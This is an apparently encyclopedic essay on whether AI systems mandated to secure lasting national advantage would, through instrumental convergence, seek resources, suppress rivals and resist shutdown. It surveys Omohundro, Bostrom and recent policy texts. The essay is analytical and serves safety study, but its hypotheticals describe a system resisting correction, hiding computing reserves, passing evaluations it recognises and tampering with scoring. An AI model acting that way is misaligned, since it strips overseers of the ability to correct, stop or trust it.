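# Instrumental convergence in AI systems told to secure national advantage

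## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different aims share some intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and staying in operation, because these help achieve almost any aim. Researchers in AI safety have used the idea since 2008 to explain how a machine with an innocuous task could do harm. It also underlies the national security argument that a state might lose control of an AI system it directs against its rivals.

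Suppose that state A instructs a capable AI system to "secure lasting advantage over state B". It instructs a second system to find flaws in 200 listed government networks by 30 June. The second system can finish its task. If its operators also fix its computing time and give no credit for a 201st network, it has a bounded subtask, which is an assignment with a stated end state, deadline, scope and resource limit, and no credit for anything beyond them. The first system has an open-ended mandate, which is an instruction that no outcome completes. However far B falls behind, A's advantage must still be secured for the future. The argument is that the first system would have strong reasons to gather resources, suppress competitors and resist being switched off, even by the government that gave it the mandate.

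### Instrumental convergence

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. If the first system adopts its instruction as intended, lasting advantage over B is its final goal, and a larger data centre is at most an instrumental one.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would come to protect itself, guard its goals against change and acquire resources. His example was a chess robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that a robot plays no chess while it is switched off, so it would give a very low score to any action that let someone switch it off. More hardware would improve its chess, and its score would not depend on who had owned the hardware before. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*,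 recalled that listeners had objected angrily, although his nine-year-old nephew followed the point easily. The inference is correct, but it remains an open question whether real systems have goals and score actions as the chess robot does.

Omohundro addressed that question with an argument from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ever improving its position by its own standards. An adversary who notices can charge it for every leg of the trip. A theorem of economics holds that an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it maximised expected utility, the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A system able to inspect and improve itself would therefore tend to remove its inconsistencies and pursue its goal more single-mindedly. The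 philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) was less convinced by the parallel argument about inconsistent beliefs. He argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent loses little by them if it expects to meet no cunning bookmaker or simply declines to bet. State A's system could not rely on this, because State B has good reason to look for its inconsistencies and exploit them.

Bostrom also gave the thesis its name and its usual form. Some instrumental goals are convergent, on his definition, in the sense that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. From this he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five:

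- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists next year can act for its goal next year;
- goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unaltered, since a later self with other goals would work for those instead;
- cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning and better information make for better decisions;
- technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values;
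- resource acquisition, since matter, energy and computing power serve nearly any project.

Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom avoided the word because it suggests an inner urge, and he pointed out that people file their tax returns without any drive to do so. Both allowed exceptions to goal-content integrity, including one that fits rivalry between states rather well. Omohundro, who credited the point to the researcher Carl Shulman, noted that an agent may gain by giving itself a new goal of retaliating at any cost and letting its opponent see that it has done so, because a visible commitment deters. A system that began with A's advantage as its only goal could therefore have a reason to start valuing retaliation for its own sake.

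The list does not include suppressing competitors. Bostrom raised it only in his conclusion, where he wrote that an agent would in many situations have reason to "eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". State A's system would have a reason to suppress competitors even without the convergence thesis, because advantage is relative and B's decline counts towards the mandate as directly as A's growth does. The thesis is more useful for explaining why the system would hoard resources beyond what its operators allot and try to avoid being switched off.

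Applying the thesis to states raises a more serious difficulty, because State A's system has a rival by definition. Bostrom's clearest case is an agent with no significant rivals, which he called a singleton. He conceded that for agents competing with others of similar power, investing in more resources may not be worthwhile, and that strategic considerations complicate the question in ways he thought nobody yet fully understood.

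### Misalignment, corrigibility and decisive advantage

An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers or overseers intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Designers may misstate the objective, and the system may follow what they wrote even if it recognises what they meant. Or training may reward the right behaviour without revealing the goal behind it, because many different goals would have produced the same behaviour. State A's leaders presumably want both lasting advantage over B and continued command of their own system, but they instruct it only to secure the advantage. If the system pursued that instruction at the expense of their command, it would be misaligned, even though they do want the advantage.

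A system is corrigible if it lets its authorised overseers correct it or switch it off. A system might carry out its mandate faithfully for years and still resist the first serious attempt to stop it. Until someone made that attempt, it could look the same as a corrigible system.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine a narrower version, decisive military advantage. They set two conditions for superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks) to confer it. The leap in military capability must be sudden, since rivals could match a gradual one or interfere before it was complete, and the system must be able to undermine nuclear deterrents. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage need not be a state. Bostrom had in mind an artificial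 agent that becomes the first superintelligence, and he thought that prospect would lead an agent with fairly unbounded goals to place a very high value on improving its own intelligence.

### The five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument about state A's system runs as follows.

1. A state's AI system comes to have lasting advantage over the state's rivals as its final goal.
2. No state of the world completes that goal.
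3. More resources, weaker rivals and continued operation all serve it.
4. A capable system pursues what serves its goal, and does so to a harmful degree.
5. Human command does not prevent this by keeping the system to bounded subtasks.

If all five hold, the system will gather resources, suppress competitors and resist shutdown further than its government intended or can easily reverse.

The instrumental convergence thesis is only part of the argument and bears mostly on premise 3. Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what many agents are likely to pursue, with only the word "implying" to connect the two. Premise 4 makes that step explicit so that readers can question it. For example, a general would often find it useful to control the treasury, but most generals never try to. The premise also needs its last clause, because a system that asks the budget office for more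 computing time is also acquiring resources, and that is no cause for concern. Mathematicians and philosophers have tried to determine with formal theorems how far usefulness leads to pursuit, and this premise has probably received the most technical work.

The orthogonality thesis, the companion idea in Bostrom's paper, gives Premise 1 some support. It holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. If that is right, one cannot assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would outgrow an aim as narrow as the advantage of one country. But the thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom was explicit that it does not show how easily anyone could give a system a particular goal. He did suggest that, if the builders are competent enough, one can predict something of a system's goals from knowing who will build it and what they will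 want it to do. What a defence ministry would want a system to do is fairly predictable.

The argument depends less on premise 2 than on the premises around it, because a system with a distant goal that it could complete would have much the same reasons to keep operating until it finished. Under an open-ended mandate, those reasons never lapse. Premise 5 addresses the most natural objection, that commanders would only ever assign tasks like the search of the 200 networks.

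The premises also don't specify how "capable" a system must be for the argument to work. Bostrom wrote mainly about superintelligence, reasoning that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has. Rendall and his co-authors also focus mainly on superintelligence, but State A's system might be much less capable.

### Who has made the argument

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, appear to come closest. They observe that the reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power and autonomy resemble those of neorealism, a school of international relations theory which holds that states seek power because no higher authority guarantees their security. In both cases, the theorist infers an agent's conduct from its situation and can leave its character aside. They connect the two subjects by arguing that leaders are likely to demand AI that serves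 their own interests, so states that want more international influence will probably build the most powerful systems. They add that states that do not put power first will tend to lose ground to those that do.

That is an argument from selection, in which competition between states would favour systems that accumulate power, whatever reasoning went on inside them. Rendall and his co-authors also make the argument from convergence, that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal. They apply it to the off-switch, arguing that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to stop people from switching it off, since being switched off would defeat nearly any aim it had. Taking national advantage as the aim would give the argument about state A, but they do not quite take that step. In their account, a machine escapes control chiefly because its values differ from its programmers',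 while the state's desire for influence explains who builds the machine and how hurriedly. They are also cautious about the probabilities, and quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it did not justify near certainty either that power-seeking by misaligned systems was a grave threat to humanity's survival or that it was no threat at all.

In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that an autonomous agent must preserve itself to have the best chance of achieving almost any long-term goal, including one given to it by human operators. On this view, the system would still need to preserve itself even though state A chose its mandate and wants it carried out.

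In an earlier chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, published in Roman Yampolskiy's collection *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (2019), Turchin and Denkenberger argue that any AI system with goals unbounded in space or time, even a benevolent one, will have the subgoal of winning power over its actual and possible rivals, and will need weapons to do it. Their list of the system's enemies begins with its owners or creators, since it must escape their containment and remove their power to turn it off. Nation states come second. They predict that this tendency will merge with the development of national defence, because a superintelligence developed in a defence establishment will take off faster than others and have distorted values.

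The chapter thus contains most of what the argument about state A needs, though in a different order, because it begins with a machine that has boundless aims of its own and turns to the military later. Turchin and Denkenberger also differ from Bostrom on the effect of competition. Bostrom thought that the presence of equals might weaken the case for gathering resources. Turchin and Denkenberger hold that rivals create a new convergent goal, which is to defeat them, but add that the strength of this goal depends on how many rivals there are and how quickly the system improves. Both views could be right, since a system that faces an equal might give up on conquest and still devote substantial resources to defence.

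Tinnirello's chapter in the same collection, *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applies to AI the branch of neorealism according to which states do best to gain as much power as they can. Rendall and his co-authors cite it for the idea that a state with a decisive advantage in superintelligence could turn the anarchy of world politics into a hierarchy. They add that if the system escapes control, the machine itself may be at the top of that hierarchy.

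### Two neighbouring fears

Instrumental convergence differs from two other common worries about AI and national power, both of which assume that the systems obey their owners. The first is that state B will build superintelligence before state A does. In Katzke and Futerman's reconstruction, this fear drives the case for an American race to superintelligence, since coming second would be intolerable if the first state to build such a system gained a decisive military advantage. The second is that A's own leaders will misuse the system. A system strong enough to subdue foreign armies would also give its controllers great power at home, and Katzke and Futerman think democratic checks probably could not survive that.

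If an attack disables B's data centres, B might find it hard to tell whether A's leaders ordered it or A's system launched it as a step in a plan that nobody in A's government approved. The argument from instrumental convergence concerns the second possibility, and the test is whether the attack would stop if A's government ordered it to.

The remedies also differ. A faster programme in A gives some protection against B getting there first, but Bengio warns that racing to beat adversaries could greatly increase both the threat to democracy and the danger of losing control. A flawless off-switch would deal with loss of control but not misuse, which it might even make worse, since whoever held the switch would have a completely reliable weapon. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that if advocates of a race believe such a system could overpower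 a superpower's armed forces, they must also accept that losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it.

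## How a government's aim could become a machine's goal

According to Premise 1, state A's AI system acquires the final goal of lasting advantage over A's rivals. Governments publish such aims, but they assign them to ministers, agencies and contractors. Some process has to turn the government's aim into the AI system's goal, and that process may produce a different goal.

### What American officials have asked for, and of whom

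The first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress should set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for and obtain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. Under the recommendation, Congress would fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multi-year contracts, and the defence secretary would give the project national priority for supplies. The recommendation does not specify what the AGI should do once it exists.

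The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a statement by Donald Trump that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This mandate is open-ended because maintaining dominance has no point of completion. But the three officials who signed the introduction described the rest of the plan as near-term policy goals for the federal government, and they assigned most of the actions to named departments.

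Trump used similar language in Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order begins with a "race for global technology dominance" and makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for a national platform for AI-assisted science, under the general leadership of the President's science adviser. The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* that the Energy Department aimed to double the productivity and impact of research. The order gives AI agents specific research tasks rather than the broad aim of dominance. They are to explore possible designs, evaluate experimental results and automate laboratory workflows.

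In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal efforts. Its purpose, according to the post quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". A few days earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, so it is not limited to machines far beyond human ability. The Force consists of officials under the Director of National Intelligence. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff and should report within 120 days, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

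None of these texts gives an AI system the aim of national advantage. This is only weak evidence against premise 1, because a government that did so would probably classify the instruction. The texts do show that people who could commission powerful systems hold this aim and often state it without an end point.

### If an operator types it in

The simplest route is for someone in A's defence ministry to write the aim into the system's instructions. For a system built on a language model, an instruction is text that the model receives along with the material it has to work on. Its developers have already trained it, and whatever goals it has come mostly from that training. The words "secure lasting advantage over state B" therefore reach a system that already has some disposition towards instructions, and what it goes on to pursue depends on that disposition. At least three final goals would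 fit:

- do what the government asks;
- do what the government would want;
- bring about national advantage.

For months, all three might lead to the same plans and reports. They lead to different behaviour when the government changes its mind. Suppose A signs a treaty under which both states close a third of their military data centres, and the ministry tells the system to choose the sites.

A system whose goal is to do what the government asks will stop pursuing national advantage when a new order replaces the order to secure it, because advantage was only an instrumental goal, a way of carrying out that order. Such a system can still be harmful. While the original order stands, it may hoard chips and sabotage a rival country's laboratories as vigorously as any critic feared, but it does so on instructions that the government can withdraw.

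A system whose goal is to do what the government would want has to work out why A signed the treaty. It might warn ministers that B will cheat, then choose the sites anyway because they have heard the warning and still want the treaty. It would also consider unwritten wishes, including the leaders' wish to stay in command of it. But it could wrongly conclude that the ministers had signed under pressure and would regret it, and then stall for their own good. It would also have to decide who counts as "the government" when the president and the legislature disagree.

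Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence should not simply obey its operators. They think it would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason that we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. A designer who agrees must leave the system some judgement about which orders conflict with those principles, and so accept some risk that it will judge badly.

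A system whose goal is national advantage would treat the treaty as an obstacle, unless it calculated that the terms favoured A. It would consider the ministers' wishes only as something to plan around. Only this system has the final goal that premise 1 describes, and only this one supports the full argument. With either of the other goals, the pursuit of advantage depends on what the government asks or wants, so ministers can end it by changing course and making clear that they mean it. A system that pursues advantage for its own sake would still have reason to continue after they had done so, which matters most if they order it to shut down.

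Giving a model the aim in a prompt seems more likely to produce one of the two deferential goals. Developers train language models on many, often conflicting instructions, and a disposition to follow whichever instruction is present fits that training better than a lasting attachment to any one of them.

The exception is a system that plans by maximising a score its builders have written, like Omohundro's chess robot. Its final goal is the written aim from the start, but the builders have to express that aim as a number. They might choose A's share of the two countries' combined computing power. If A has 60 units and B has 40, A's share is 60%. Doubling A's capacity would raise it to 75% (120 out of 160), and so would halving B's (60 out of 80). The ministers may have had the first method in mind, but the score would give the system no reason to prefer expanding A's capacity over sabotaging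 B's.

Evaluators can test whether a system still pursues an old aim by changing its instruction. They could tell the system in one trial to secure A's advantage and in another to restore parity with B, then compare the plans. If the parity plan kept an undisclosed reserve of computing power for A, something other than the instruction would be influencing the plan. Finding no such sign would be less informative, because a system that was still pursuing A's advantage and recognised the test would have good reason to pass it.

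### If training rewards beating a rival

The ministry could also train the aim into the system without stating it. It might have the system play A in thousands of simulated crises against another system playing B, with a reward of +1 whenever A finishes ahead and −1 whenever B does. This is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the system after each round to make behavior that earned a high reward more likely. Any goal the system acquires is a by-product of these changes to its behavior.

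Rendall and his co-authors raised the difficulty that several goals would earn exactly the same rewards. The system might be trying to win the game as the umpires score it, to obtain the reward by any available means, or to leave A stronger than B. A system that was only trying to win the game would have no reason to act against the real state B, although it might tamper with the scoring software. Premise 1 requires the system to pursue A's advantage in the world outside the game.

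Even so, contests seem a more plausible source of that goal than instructions. Training on instructions rewards a system for doing as it is told, whereas the contests reward it for the outcome. If no simulated government ever calls off an operation, the system is never rewarded for complying with such a decision. Designers could correct this by adding rounds in which A's president accepts a draw when A is close to winning, and rewarding the system for taking the draw.

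Rounds like these would also make a good test if they were held back from training. A system that fought on after its president had settled would have learned to value winning above instructions. The umpires could also deliberately misscore some rounds, counting a disaster for A as a win, to see whether the system chose the disaster. If it did, its goal would be the score, and it would care little about what happened to A.

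A ministry might prefer to reward results in the real world. The White House's Action Plan recommends that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies regularly compare the adoption of AI tools by the United States, its competitors and its adversaries' security establishments. These comparisons are meant to help officials adjust their own adoption programmes, but an engineer could turn them into a reward. Training on them would be awkward, because national standing changes slowly and for many reasons at once, while reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts with prompt results. The reward is therefore more likely to come from simulations, and a goal learned in simulations might not carry over to real rivalry.

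### If a system learns more than anyone meant to teach

A system might also acquire the aim from narrower work, even if no one told it to seek national advantage or rewarded it for doing so. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that leads to the right behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Katzke and Futerman warn of this problem when they write that a superintelligence might not form an accurate internal representation of its goals even if its designers specified them adequately.

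Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to pursue the wrong goal.

Country A's defence ministry might train a system to find flaws in country B's networks, repair flaws in A's own, forecast B's chip production and prepare A's side of trade negotiations. The designers want four separate skills, but the rewarded answers in all four kinds of task also tend to leave A better placed against B. A system that had learned to keep A ahead of B would therefore do well at all four.

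A system that had learned to follow the instructions for each task, or to produce whatever the graders approve of, would earn the same rewards, so nothing in the record of rewards singles out national advantage as the goal. The video game doesn't make that goal much more likely either, because the agent there learned something cruder than its designers intended, and national advantage is a far more elaborate idea than a flaw in a network. A language model has read a great deal about states and their rivalries, so it does have the idea available, but that is far from adopting it as a final goal.

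It is therefore doubtful that misgeneralisation would give a system this particular aim. But a system that learned some other unintended goal might still seek power as a means to it, and A would then have a dangerous system even though premise 1 was false.

Detecting a misgeneralised goal requires testing the system in situations that never came up in training and in which the candidate goals would lead to different actions. Evaluators could, for instance, ask the system to repair a flaw in a network that B also uses, where a thorough repair would help B more than A. But they have to think of the right situation in advance, and ministry staff may not suspect that the system has learned anything about B.

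Examining the system's internal workings, which researchers call interpretability, might reveal a goal that tests had missed. The White House devotes a section of its plan to investing in "breakthroughs" in interpretability, control and robustness. Finding such a goal would need a breakthrough, because an inspector would have to distinguish a system that pursues national advantage from one that only understands it.

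### Whether the system would be an agent at all

All three routes assume a system that pursues goals over time and acts without waiting for approval. A ministry could avoid the problem by not building such a system, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely where the stakes are highest. They write that a superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive military advantage would probably be a goal-directed agent able to act autonomously, and that this autonomy would be a key part of its military potential. They contrast it with nuclear weapons, which by their nature require people to be involved.

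They give little defence of this claim, but their account of decisive advantage suggests one. Besides undermining nuclear deterrents, the system would have to overcome existing armed forces, the other leading AI systems and any plausible coalition of the two. The sudden leap this requires might come from AI that had begun to automate AI research. If a committee had to approve each step, the state would lose much of the speed this depends on. A government that wanted a decisive advantage and expected its rivals to build agents would have a strong incentive to build its own.

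The claim assumes that superintelligence would confer a decisive military advantage, which Katzke and Futerman accept only for the sake of argument. It also concerns only the form of the system. An autonomous agent's final goal could be to do what the government asks, so anyone defending premise 1 still needs to explain how the agent would come to pursue national advantage instead.

A state might also gain its advantage without any such agent. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that several narrow systems, each superhuman at one kind of work, might bring economic benefits similar to those of a general system. They also note that AI might spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. Citing work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on general-purpose technologies, they suggest that a state could then remain competitive without the most advanced systems.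 In that case, one program might schedule freight and another search for new alloys, while the aim of staying ahead of B remained in the ministry's strategy papers.

Much official policy fits this picture, in which a country can gain ground when a hospital changes supplier, better than it fits a single strategic agent. The White House identifies slow adoption, especially by large organisations, as the main obstacle to AI, and its online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* attributes growth and new jobs ultimately to the uses of technology. In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was concerned with how widely American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual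 Report to Congress* (2026) includes a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI production, from silicon wafers to finished models.

This alternative makes premise 1 less likely without refuting it. Rivals can match gradual gains, so a government that wants a decisive lead may not be content with them. The commissioners who called for a crash AGI programme in 2024 evidently wanted something faster. Agents are also coming into use for more ordinary reasons, for example as laboratory assistants in the Genesis Mission. And a large set of narrow systems needs a person, staff or AI system to divide the large aim into subtasks. The aim stays with people if a committee of officials does this, but if the ministry finds the committee too slow and gives the job to an AI system, that system receives the whole mandate. It then matters a great deal which of the three goals the system has.

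## Why lasting advantage is never complete

Suppose premise 1 is true and state A's system pursues lasting advantage over B for its own sake. By premise 2, this goal can never be completed, but that alone is no cause for alarm. A thermostat never finishes keeping a room at 20°C either, yet it leaves the heating off for much of the day because the room is already warm enough. The argument also requires that the system always have something left to do that would improve its prospects. Whether it does depends partly on the wording of the mandate and partly on how the system chooses among its options.

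### Relative, indefinite and uncertain

"Advantage is necessarily relative," as Katzke and Futerman put it. A factory that has made 10,000 drones still has 10,000 drones whatever the neighbouring country does. But if country A has 120 units of computing power and country B has 100, B can erase A's lead by building 20 more. A's success therefore always depends on how much computing power B's government chooses to build, so weakening B would also count as progress.

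Even a decisive strategic advantage may not stop B's efforts from mattering. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that being much more powerful is enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed in all three. The few people of North Sentinel Island have very simple technology but have kept outsiders away, often by force, although Mateusz concedes that outsiders have little to gain there. He also finds that advocates of a race to such AI have not convincingly explained what winning would mean. Even if A's system dominated B completely, it would still have to keep B from recovering.

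That follows because "lasting" sets no end date. In an essay that both of these works quote, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", and use it to bring about an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A state can finish gaining a temporary lead, but it would have to keep working indefinitely to make the resulting order eternal.

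A's system could also never be certain that it was ahead, because B has good reason to hide its strength. Suppose the system assigns a 10% probability to B having a secret data centre, and each search would find such a centre 80% of the time. If one search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2%, and after a second to about 0.4%. It never reaches zero, so another search always has some value. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the second search is as good as the first, when B may have learned from the first where A looks.

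### What a long horizon does to the incentive

Suppose B has the same chance, h, of overtaking A in every year. A's lead then survives T years with probability (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly chance that B overtakes A | Lead survives 1 year | 50 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 99.5% | 95.1% |

Cutting the yearly risk of losing the lead from 1% to 0.1% raises the chance of keeping it through this year by 0.9 percentage points, and the chance of keeping it for 50 years by 34.6 points. Most of a system's incentive to go on reducing risk therefore comes from having a long-term goal.

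With a horizon of 50 years, the incentive to reduce the risk eventually fades. A further cut to 0.01% adds only 4.4 points to the chance of keeping the lead, and the system might reasonably decide that this isn't worth the trouble. Over 500 years, the same cut adds about 34 points. With no end date, any fixed yearly risk makes it certain that B will eventually overtake A. The system has a chance of keeping the lead forever only if it keeps reducing the risk. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the lead would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever.

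Designers could weaken this incentive by making later years count for less. If each year of leading is worth 5% less than the year before, a lead that is certain to last forever is worth the same as 19 years at full value. With a 1% yearly risk of losing the lead, it is worth 15.8 years, and with a 0.1% risk it is worth 18.6, so the system would gain little by reducing the risk further. But a year of advantage 50 years from now would count for only about 8% as much as a year now, and a minister who asked for lasting advantage might not accept that.

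The formula treats B's overtaking as final, although A might catch up again, and it assumes that more effort always lowers the risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state might attack a rival close to a decisive military advantage, so A could make itself less safe by trying to become safer. A careful system would therefore prefer measures that B would not notice. But the desire to remove the last bit of risk can also favour violence. Mateusz suggests that a government that expected to win an AI race might still strike first, to bring its chance of losing as close to zero as possible.

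### Whether a threshold would help

A ministry that saw this problem might ask for less by telling the system to "stay 20% ahead in computing power". A 60% lead would then have no value in itself, but the system would still have reason to seek one, because a larger lead makes it less likely that A's lead will ever drop below 20%. If A has 120 units to B's 100, B's next data centre breaks the condition. If A has 160, B can grow by a third before that happens.

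Bostrom made the general argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), using the example of an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. The AI can judge only from its perceptions whether it has succeeded, and a sensible reasoner never gives zero probability to having made a mistake. If the AI maximises its probability of success, it will therefore do better to make more paperclips than to stop. Bostrom imagined it building an enormous computer to think about obscure ways it might have failed. John Danaher quotes the main passage in his discussion of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

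This argument assumes, as Bostrom recognised, that the AI has no better use for its resources and loses nothing by using them. With paperclips, a very small penalty for each recount would be enough to make the AI stop, because a few recounts remove almost all the uncertainty. A's system would be harder to stop this way, because its uncertainty about B would be substantial and B would keep adding to it.

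### Limits that a drafter could add

A deadline is the one limit a ministry can't add to the mandate without contradicting the word "lasting". An order to "keep A ahead until 31 December 2030" may be sensible, but the result would not be lasting advantage. In *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter for a reading group, Katja Grace suggested that short time horizons would make an AI less inclined to invest in infrastructure. She suggested the same of goals that take few resources to fulfil, but the more resources B is willing to commit to competing, the more A will need to stay ahead.

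The phrase does allow an accepted probability of success, such as 95%, but this helps less the longer the lead has to last. To be 95% sure of leading for one year, the system can tolerate a 5% risk of being overtaken. For five years it can tolerate about 1% a year, and for fifty only about 0.1% a year. According to Danaher, Bostrom objected that nobody could be sure the AI would reach 95% in a way humans would find intuitive. Danaher did not know what to make of this, because it is hard to say how seriously to take remote possibilities involving a superintelligence. A more ordinary difficulty for A's system is that someone has to estimate the probability, and B could lower it overnight by announcing a new chip.

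A cap on effort is also compatible with the phrase. The ministry could allot the system 10,000 chips and forbid it to use any others. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) recommends thinking of AI agents in general as pursuing goals with bounded resources. Drawing on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, it suggests that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and can do. But a maximiser with 10,000 chips would still use all of them and would do better with more. The cap would also have to cover work the system got other machines to do. One reader of Grace's summary, who proposed an energy limit, thought the limit should include all activity under the AI's control.

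*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for limiting an agent's capabilities. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect version of what people want will cause a catastrophe, unless its designers specify the objective in astronomical detail. An agent with sufficiently constrained capabilities can use the same imperfect objective to improve on present conditions. The constraint keeps the agent close to the policies that look best without any information from that objective. This constraint differs from a limit on chips, and a ministry would still have to work out how tight to make either one.

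A ministry could also try to change how the system chooses by making it a satisficer, an agent that looks for a good enough option and stops when it has one. Stuart Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that such an agent might be as dangerous as a maximiser. His satisficer stops when its expected utility reaches a set level. With a target of nine paperclips, it can stop once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But it could also reach the target by turning itself into a maximiser, and this may be the easiest way for a system that can rewrite its own code.

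A commenter on the post gave the example of a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips that faces a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight. If it wins, it is offered nine, and if it refuses those it gets ten. The satisficer can predict that it would accept the nine, so it would average only 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the nine to get ten, and so would average nine. The satisficer can therefore meet its target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

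Other commenters replied that an agent whose prospects already met its target would have no reason to change. That seems right, but it helps A only a little, since a capable rival would often push the system's prospects below the target. The commenters also pointed out that the definition doesn't specify which of several good-enough options the agent takes. A gamble with a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so it meets the target even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. Designers can discourage such gambles by giving the agent no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. But the agent is then a maximiser with bounded utility, so Bostrom's argument about endless checking applies again.

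A more promising approach is to aim at a target exactly. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes algorithms that try to make the expected value of some variable equal a given figure. If that figure were a 95% chance of keeping the lead, the system would treat 99% as a miss and have a reason to stop at 95%. If B's progress then lowered the chance to 90%, the system would start again. A's goal would remain incomplete, but the system would be idle some of the time, like the thermostat.

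A careful drafter might combine these limits in one order: "Until 31 December 2030, keep A's computing power at least 20% above B's, using only the 10,000 chips assigned to you. Take no further action while the joint staff puts the chance of success at 90% or more." This task is over on 1 January 2031, whether or not it succeeded, but the ministry would still want to be ahead of B and would probably issue another order.

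### Three harder instructions

The goal "Deter an invasion this year" has a deadline and a result that anyone can check at the end of the year. A maximiser could still find ways to make an invasion a little less likely within the year, but it would gain little by hoarding resources for later. However, because nothing after the deadline counts towards the goal, the system might deter B with threats that made war more likely the following spring, or use up missiles that A would need by then. To prevent this, the drafter would have to add a condition about the situation the system leaves behind.

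"Keep a second-strike force" means keeping enough nuclear weapons safe from a surprise attack to be able to retaliate. This is a standing task, meaning that it requires maintaining a condition with no end date. It is much less open-ended in practice than lasting advantage, because a fairly small force may be enough and B can have one too. If A has four submarines at sea and B has an independent 10% chance of locating each, the chance that B finds all four is 1 in 10,000. A fifth submarine would reduce that to 1 in 100,000, but most governments would probably spend the money on something else. The Soviet Union and the United States cooperated on this in 1990, when, as Katzke and Futerman recount, they agreed to give priority to "highly survivable systems" so that neither would be tempted to strike first.

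The calculation fails if B finds a tracking method that works on every submarine, because the four chances are then no longer independent. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could threaten retaliatory forces in this general way. A system that pursued its task thoroughly might conclude that it had to stop B from developing superintelligence, which would turn a modest standing task into an attempt to control B's research.

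"Never fall behind" is close to the original mandate, although it sounds like the least aggressive of the three because parity would satisfy it. "Never" has no end date, so no fixed yearly risk of falling behind is low enough. Both states could in principle comply by staying level, but neither can see exactly how strong the other is. Suppose each has 100 units of computing power and can measure the other's only to within 10%. A has to allow for the possibility that B has 110, so it builds up to 110. B then measures A at 110, has to allow for 121, and builds up to 121. Neither has a reason to stop, even though each is following a purely defensive instruction.

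### Whether a system could settle for what states accept

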